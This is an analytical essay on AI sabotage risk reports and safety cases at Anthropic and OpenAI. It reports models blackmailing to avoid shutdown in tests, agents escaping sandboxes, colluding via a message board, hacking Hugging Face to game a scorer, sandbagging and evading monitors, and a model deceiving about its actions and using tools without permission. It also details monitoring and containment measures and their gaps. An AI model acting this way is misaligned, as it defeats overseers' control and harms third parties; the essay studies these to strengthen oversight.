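In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) relied on a mixture of inability, good dispositions and monitoring. Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months and hadn't reached the threshold at which Anthropic's policy would require such an argument, but the company wanted to practise making one. The analysis took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

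Anthropic first claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own. The model still made basic arithmetic errors and made up software functions. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4 was faking these weaknesses, because the company had trained it hard to be reliable and the weaknesses fitted the gradual improvement from earlier models.

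Anthropic also claims that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. It tested this in three ways:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing | When it reasoned in writing first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task |
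| Research sandbagging | Do worse at machine-learning research without a weaker monitor noticing | It generally either sabotaged the work obviously or did it adequately |
| Subversion strategy | Misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks | Extremely poor in the conditions most like real use |

Anthropic admits that it isn't confident it brought out the model's full ability on any of them. With a better setup, the model might have been more capable of sabotage.

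The third claim is that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Before release, Anthropic ran well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test, and staff spent hundreds of hours probing the model. They found that in extreme invented situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. But it nearly always described openly what it was doing, and the testers found no sign of a hidden plan behind it.

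Anthropic had earlier tested whether these auditing methods could find a hidden problem. In two exercises, it used them on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the methods caught the behaviour both times. Planting known problems is a sensible way to test an auditor, and it would have helped the Nimrod reviewers too.

### Nine pathways to harm

Anthropic then considered nine ways in which sabotage could lead towards a catastrophe. Most concern the use of Opus 4 inside Anthropic, where the model gets powerful tools early and could do the most damage to AI safety work. For each pathway, Anthropic judged how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the acts would be, and how much comfort to take from its dispositions and from monitoring:

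| Pathway | Acts needed | Comfort from dispositions | Comfort from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back effort across safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving backdoors in code for later models | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Fairly frequent, fairly difficult | Strong | Moderate |
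| Leaking the company's secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unsupervised on Anthropic's systems | Fairly frequent, difficult | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Frequent, fairly difficult | Strong | Moderate |

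The frequency matters because even poor monitoring will usually catch a model that keeps trying. If monitors notice one attempt in 20, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%), while a model that needs only one attempt has a 95% chance.

This is why Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, which take one simple act. It tested for them by running 11 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, Opus 4 came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it never leaked anything. If all 110 runs were independent, they would rule out a leak rate above about 2.7%. But runs of the same scenario resemble each other, and if each scenario counts as only one trial, the results would rule out only rates above about 24%. Anthropic also relies partly on the argument that a leak is far from a catastrophe.

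Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because its staff couldn't agree on one. It also listed findings that would cast doubt on the conclusion, including a new method that halved the model's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests, and a model attempting something unexpected and seriously misaligned after passing an audit. An inability case needs expiry conditions like these. They mattered immediately, because Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report didn't cover, by the time it was published.

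### What METR found

Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. The reviewers read the unredacted text, a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and sample data from the tests. They also had Anthropic answer a checklist of assumptions, including that the company knew of no reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent.

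One of these questions exposed an error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and much of Anthropic's case depends on being able to read them. Anthropic revised the report and said it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

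METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it had three significant objections to the final text. One was that Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad goals without reasoning about them in writing. Anthropic had shown only that the model was bad at hiding complex reasoning, and leaving a goal unmentioned may not require complex reasoning.

METR raised a similar objection about evaluation awareness. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 wasn't reliable enough to recognise every test and hide its behaviour without giving itself away. METR replied that training might teach a model to recognise tests without any written reasoning, so the model's clumsiness on hard tasks offered little reassurance.

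Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the audit would find such a goal 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If the model can recognize tests, and the audit would therefore find the goal only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 3.6%.

METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that some pathways, such as poisoning training data, would be difficult for the model. It also thought the exercises with deliberately trained models were weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested, because the planted behaviour was broad and easy to trigger. Finding it is little evidence that the auditors would catch something rare and subtle.

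METR accepted the conclusion largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models hadn't behaved badly. That seems a fair judgement for this model, but it relies on the two kinds of evidence that weaken fastest as new models are released.

METR was also limited in what it could check. It interviewed only one employee to confirm the company's answers, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model. METR has acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information before publication but made no changes.

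### The Responsible Scaling Policy drops a pledge to pause

Anthropic soon had a more practical reason to write these reports. By February 2026, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Above that threshold, its policy required an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but published a sabotage report anyway because it had promised one for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

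Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 again rates the risk as "very low but not negligible", but it structures the argument differently. One of its main claims is now that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment of its own alignment, which makes METR's worry about evaluation awareness hard for a reviewer to miss. METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating but questioned several supporting claims and suspected that some misbehaviour had gone undetected.

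Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which it publishes regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models, with provisions for outside review. Sabotage is the first threat covered in the February *Risk Report* (2026).

The new policy also dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the staff member who led the rewrite defends it, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if competitors did not.

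Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic and, on balance, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. Both points seem right. A false promise to pause would have been worse than none, but people who trusted the promise have good reason to trust the next one less.

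Later changes moved a little power away from the company's managers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but did not specify when it would.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's alignment risk ratings barely changed through the early summer of 2026. In June, it corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the summary gave the risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). For Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, Mowshowitz quotes a rating of "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

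Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's risk report covers the company's models as of 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, so the higher rating wasn't a judgement on that model.

One of the incidents happened during AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5. According to rud.is (2026), this evaluation was the immediate cause of many changes in the August report. AISI, which had removed the normal safeguards and deliberately given the model internet access, reported sustained and potentially harmful activity. Anthropic's new rating was provisional because the company published it before reviewing the transcripts.

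According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had also disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The models were taking hacking tests that the organizers had failed to contain, so these breaches are not evidence of a hidden plan. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test. But the same belief can lead a model to do real damage if it mistakes a real company's network for part of the exercise, as may have happened here.

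The breaches do weaken the assurances in other ways. In the pilot report, Anthropic took reassurance from Opus 4's inability to carry out long, complicated plans. That reassurance doesn't extend to models that can break into real organisations. Anthropic had also relied on noticing a few clear warning signs in time to respond. Yet the earliest of these evaluations took place in April, and Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in June and July. Either it hadn't noticed the breaches when it wrote those ratings, which counts against its monitoring, or it didn't think they changed the rating, which is hard to reconcile with the higher rating in August.

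Under the standard Anthropic set in 2025, seriously misaligned behaviour from an audited model calls the audit methods into question. It is debatable whether a breach in a misconfigured test qualifies, but Anthropic was right to reopen the argument and deserves credit for raising its rating publicly. The conclusion about Opus 4 may well still hold, since it was a much weaker model.

The August argument is more formal than the pilot's. Anthropic separates misbehaviour it has already seen, hidden misalignment that would appear almost everywhere, and hidden misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it considers roughly how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. But most of the answers depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving evidence. If that claim is false,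 the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment is weak evidence that there isn't any.

The report also discloses several lapses that Anthropic could have kept quiet about, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One was that Anthropic's training had again put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the same problem that METR had uncovered through its questions in 2025. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but disclosures like these changed his mind.

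Without numbers, it is hard to tell how much worse "low" is than "very low". The risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold. Anthropic has a point that any number would be partly guesswork, but the words are too, and readers can't use them to check whether the rating changed as much as the evidence did.

### Ryan Greenblatt's case for candid risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks developers should stop aiming for strong safety cases. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) considers a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives within about four years. A convincing case would require a solution to scheming and security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the model. Greenblatt doubts that companies will manage either in time, or that they will slow down voluntarily if they can't.

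He also worries, much as Nancy Leveson does, that writing a safety case biases researchers. He would rather they assess the risk candidly and gather evidence that could persuade others of a danger. He thinks a test designed for a safety case has little value if a bad result wouldn't change what anyone does.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticizing a poor version of the method. They say a good safety case already brings together the evidence about hazards that he wants developers to gather. This reply answers his worry about bias better than his worry about time, because good practice will not produce a solution to scheming by a given date.

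Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, defends the exercise for a different reason, which is that trying to write a safety case made him think harder about problems too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a model behaves dangerously once in a million conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations has about a 0.3% chance of catching it, while a service with ten million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily. But Clymer thinks risk reports are the better aim for now, partly because they take less work and meet less political resistance.

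Events since 2025 mostly support Greenblatt's forecast. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and its sabotage reports have become the kind of candid assessment he wanted. The reports have given outsiders a good deal of information that a document written to win approval might have left out.

A risk report, unlike a safety case, doesn't set a point at which the developer has to stop. If the argument in a safety case isn't good enough, the system stays off the market. When Anthropic raised its rating in August 2026, it said it didn't plan to release its most powerful internal model, "Model 2", but Axios reports that it wasn't slowing development broadly. Nobody outside the company could say what rating would have made it slow down.

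## OpenAI in 2026: a breach, a restricted release and safety cases for training

OpenAI has a written policy on when it must stop developing a model. In August 2026 it had to decide whether a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that point. A month earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt its own safeguards.

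### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability would make an existing danger significantly worse, while one with Critical capability could create a danger with no real precedent. For cyberattacks, the thresholds are roughly these:

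| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| When OpenAI needs safeguards | Before release | During development as well |

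At either level, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical cyber capability, the framework adds that OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Most of the decision therefore depends on the word "sufficiently". A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI fills all three roles that Buhl and colleagues describe, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

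When OpenAI wrote this version of the framework in April 2025, it still relied on inability arguments. It said its models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but it expected this to change soon. By February 2026, it was treating a new model as High for cyberattacks.

OpenAI had also warned in the framework that a model skilled at hacking, and able to work for a long time without direction, might get around sandboxes and monitors. The company could then lose its means of controlling every other risk. The framework therefore calls for safeguards against misaligned models before OpenAI uses a High-capability model internally on a large scale. But the breach happened during a capability test, which isn't obviously large-scale internal use.

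### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models have to find and exploit flaws in software. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that it never intended to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, as AISI does in its tests for the same reason. The test's safety therefore depended mainly on containment, the claim that the models couldn't reach anything outside their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers).

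OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report show how that claim failed:

| What containment depended on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | They reached it in May and again in July, through an internal service that supplied approved software |
| Agents on separate tasks can't communicate | They used the same service as a message board |
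| Agents that can't solve a task will stop | Many kept looking for other ways to get the answer |
| Staff will quickly notice and stop an escape | OpenAI uncovered the July escape 11 days after it began |

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the software service had undiscovered flaws. Containment therefore worked only if the models couldn't find such flaws. The evaluation was meant to measure how good they were at finding flaws, so OpenAI had in effect assumed a low score to make the test safe.

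Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's view, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Most already had the answers they had been told to find, but they had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent got its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve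 their scores.

The choice of tasks contributed too. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. These made up 22% of its 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it.

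Some agents read the message board, recognised that the others were hacking a real company, and refused to take part. One hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A developer that tests one agent at a time could easily miss this kind of failure, since an agent that behaves well alone may follow instructions from other agents.

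### Two months of warnings

The breach began long before July. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried to break through to the internet but failed. Within a week, agents were leaving each other notes. Around 26 May, agents got internet access, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board and a route into the network. According to the OpenAI technical report, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the service failed because the agents had overloaded it. After finding that agents had taken administrator control of the service, staff repaired the flaws they knew about. They resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

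The managers who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The Nimrod's safety case had a similar gap, because nobody asked the crews and maintainers, who knew where fuel leaked. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

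According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is valuable evidence about the agents, but that period excludes the decision not to stop the June run and the agents' week inside OpenAI's own network. The public must therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings, though OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them.

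OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for reading a model's written reasoning on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in this kind of test. These are reasons to think the public products were safer than the test environment, but they also mean OpenAI had left some of its best protections out of tests designed to bring out dangerous abilities.

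### Was Astra a Critical model?

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it tightened security and carried out smaller-scale work.

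OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

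The threshold requires success against "many" such systems, and OpenAI described only these two in detail. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that two weren't enough. Faced with this doubt, OpenAI chose more protection, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. The company stopped a good deal of work and moved Astra to stricter security, but never stopped all development. It also confirmed the Critical rating in the same document that described the new safeguards, so Astra was never officially Critical while its safeguards were still unspecified. A stricter rule would take effect as soon as a company can't rule out that a model is Critical.

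### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised two risks: that people would use the model for serious attacks, and that the model would carry out attacks nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and *Path to Astra* support the decision mainly by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
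|---|---|---|
| Astra resists misuse | It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol | Attackers can invent new jailbreaks |
| It doesn't attack systems outside its task | It made no attempts in tests based on the July breach, while Sol made them in 56% | OpenAI knew what had gone wrong in July when it trained Astra |
| It misbehaves less in everyday work | It received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | Monitors may miss more of what Astra does |
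| Monitors will catch misbehaviour that remains | OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to |

The refusal rate is a large improvement but not a strong barrier on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone making ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. With Sol, the figure would be over 99%. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, monitors activity across conversations, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

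OpenAI also limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity features at first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This is probably the easiest part of the decision to defend, because an attacker without access to the features has to gain it as well as get past the model's refusals.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra checks can interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue. That will help with false alarms, but a hurried user has a reason to approve the action without checking it carefully. If the task reaches Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor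 stops it outright.

OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could fail evaluations on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI notes that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests, and that it found no sign of Astra concealing messages inside innocent-looking text.

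This finding weakens the evidence from the coding tasks. Suppose Sol misbehaves seriously in 100 tasks and monitors flag 90 of them. If they flag Astra in only 45, Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitors catching 90%. Or it may have misbehaved in 100, with the monitors catching fewer than half. Monitors also examine what a model does, so the second explanation is probably too pessimistic, but the flag count can't rule it out.

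### AISI's simulated attack

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a fully simulated environment, Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope could still be true, because completing an attack takes skill as well as starting one. For example, Sol might have started an attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in 10% of those attempts, while Astra started one in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeded. Astra would then be almost five times as likely to complete an attack, despite starting half as many.

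Even on that favourable reading, Astra attacked something it shouldn't have in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs, though it had made no attempts in OpenAI's tests based on the breach. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model with a 29.2% chance of attacking in each run would get through even 20 independent runs without an attack only about once in a thousand times. The scenarios or the versions of the model probably differed in some way that mattered. OpenAI's tests therefore don't show how Astra will behave in situations unlike the July breach.

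AISI's result also doesn't show what Astra does in normal use, when the classifiers are on. OpenAI could reasonably release a model with this tendency if the other safeguards reliably stopped it. But its case for release then depends more on monitoring, which OpenAI had just found to work less well on Astra than on Sol.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

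The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, which is reasonable because a model that misleads users about its work is also a poor product. It would be harder for OpenAI to hold back a model that customers loved but that had failed a test for a rare and catastrophic behaviour.

OpenAI's public explanation of both decisions relied heavily on comparing the new model with the previous one. GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse. This comparison is a useful minimum standard because it prevents a company from getting steadily more careless. But a model that misbehaves half as often as the last one and does four times as much harm each time is twice as dangerous. The test under the framework is whether the remaining risk is low enough, and *Path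 to Astra* gives neither an estimate of that risk nor a limit to compare it with.

### Safety cases for training

On 20 September an agent in a training run again got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, through a configuration error, and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The run didn't involve GPT-6.1 Astra. The escape came after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its containment, and it happened during training, which a safety case for release wouldn't normally cover.

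OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three technical parts:

| Part | What a developer would need to show | Measures OpenAI suggests |
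|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training doesn't reward cheating or teach the model to hide it | Review the training tasks, penalise attempts to hack the test environment, keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders |
| Containment | The model can't escape with the abilities it has now | Have versions of the model from the current run attack the sandbox and every service it can reach |
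| Monitoring | Someone will stop misbehaviour before it causes harm | Use live monitors that miss very little, and alerts that call a person and pause the run |

OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set limits beyond which training must stop. Hiding the model's reasoning from the graders addresses the problem that METR's questions exposed at Anthropic, where training may have taught a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

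The false assumption behind the July breach was that the model couldn't find unknown flaws in a service. The advice on containment corrects this by having the developer use the model to look for such flaws first. OpenAI says a safety analysis should come before this search, because the search could itself be dangerous. Another defeater, which is harder to deal with, is that a model trying to escape could report most of the flaws it found and withhold one.

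According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also say that several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a run, and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

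Individual vetoes would protect against the kind of failure that occurred with the Nimrod, where each organisation relied on the others, but only if every reviewer reads the case. Automatic pauses put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, staff investigated an alert and let the agents continue. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

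OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, which it attributes to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. Rigor is also harder to achieve because an AI system, unlike a jet engine, might try to escape while it is being tested.

The guidelines are still closer to a list of good practices than to an argument. To turn them into a safety case, a developer would have to make a claim that a reviewer could find false, such as "no agent in this run will have internet access for more than two hours", and then show how the measures support the claim and what would happen if one of them failed.

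### What the monitoring results show

OpenAI published some of the evidence for such a claim on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer system. Simple detectors first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an AI investigator examines anything suspicious in more detail. People handle the cases that may need intervention. Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding work go straight to the AI reviewer.

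For other activity, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the first layer passes. The sample is good for estimating how much that layer misses, but it is weak protection against a single dangerous act, which it would usually not include.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the breach to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The replay therefore shows that the monitors can catch an attack the company had studied closely, but gives little evidence of whether they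 would catch a new one.

The September escape is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is only one case, and the monitors caught it. To estimate how many escapes they miss, OpenAI would need another method, such as planting simulated escapes without telling the monitoring team.

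OpenAI's published targets give a rough idea of the safety margin. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and gives staff another 30 minutes to decide whether the alert is false. If each step took the full time, an agent could be loose for 90 minutes. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The July agents took more than 30 hours, about 20 times as long as the 90 minutes, so the margin looks comfortable for now. An agent that worked faster or could hide from the monitors for a few hours would shrink it.

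Monitoring is also expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that it added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company under pressure to cut costs might monitor less, so a safety case should state how much monitoring it depends on.

### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) connects these measures to the rest of a model's life cycle. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before OpenAI releases it to the public.

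OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it doesn't yet trust the model, so it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. When employees then use the model, it has wider access, including to the company's code and internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product.

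This progression is sensible, but the last part is difficult. The evidence that a model is aligned comes largely from watching it while it is confined. OpenAI has to argue that the model will behave equally well once it has more opportunities, but a model waiting for a chance to misbehave would look just as good during research. The July breach was an easier problem in this respect because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

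The post is also vague about who has to approve each step. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions and the board's committee may oversee them. This leaves unclear which models the board would hear about before they advanced.

### Does this answer the whole-life objection?

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model instead of covering its whole life. They want a developer to show how safety concerns affected its earlier decisions. For example, the developer might have changed the training data to limit what the model learned about weapons. Before adopting a new design, its managers might have considered whether better performance was worth making the model's reasoning harder to read.

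The Hugging Face breach supports this objection. The harm occurred while OpenAI was gathering the kind of evidence a developer would use in a safety case for release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so it would have had no reason to write such a case.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address the objection by requiring an argument during training, when the developer can still correct a badly designed task or stop rewarding a model for cheating. Both problems contributed to the July breach. Repeated reviews also give managers several chances to stop training.

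But the guidelines cover only RL, not pretraining (the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) or the model's use by employees and the public, for which OpenAI has separate reviews. Feakins and colleagues had already criticised a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. Separate cases can each look sound even if none of them covers a problem that one stage causes in another.

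OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, then released it with monitoring as one of its main safeguards. A whole-life safety case would have required OpenAI to decide before training how readable the model's reasoning had to remain, check this during training, and explain what it would change if the reasoning became less readable. OpenAI investigated and disclosed the problem, and it now assesses monitorability during training, but it hasn't said what result would have stopped it from releasing Astra.

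Feakins and colleagues also think that a developer's culture matters more as its models become more capable. OpenAI's plan to include safety cases in managers' performance reviews is a step towards a stronger safety culture. But David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, has resigned, saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that these reports included Astra's. Robinson's judgement carries some weight because he led the writing, though it doesn't show that the reports were wrong.

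Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it says will complement its safety cases, though they will see only what it agrees to show them. California sued OpenAI the same month. The state's claims are allegations, but in a lawsuit a court can order a company to hand over internal records it has not agreed to share.

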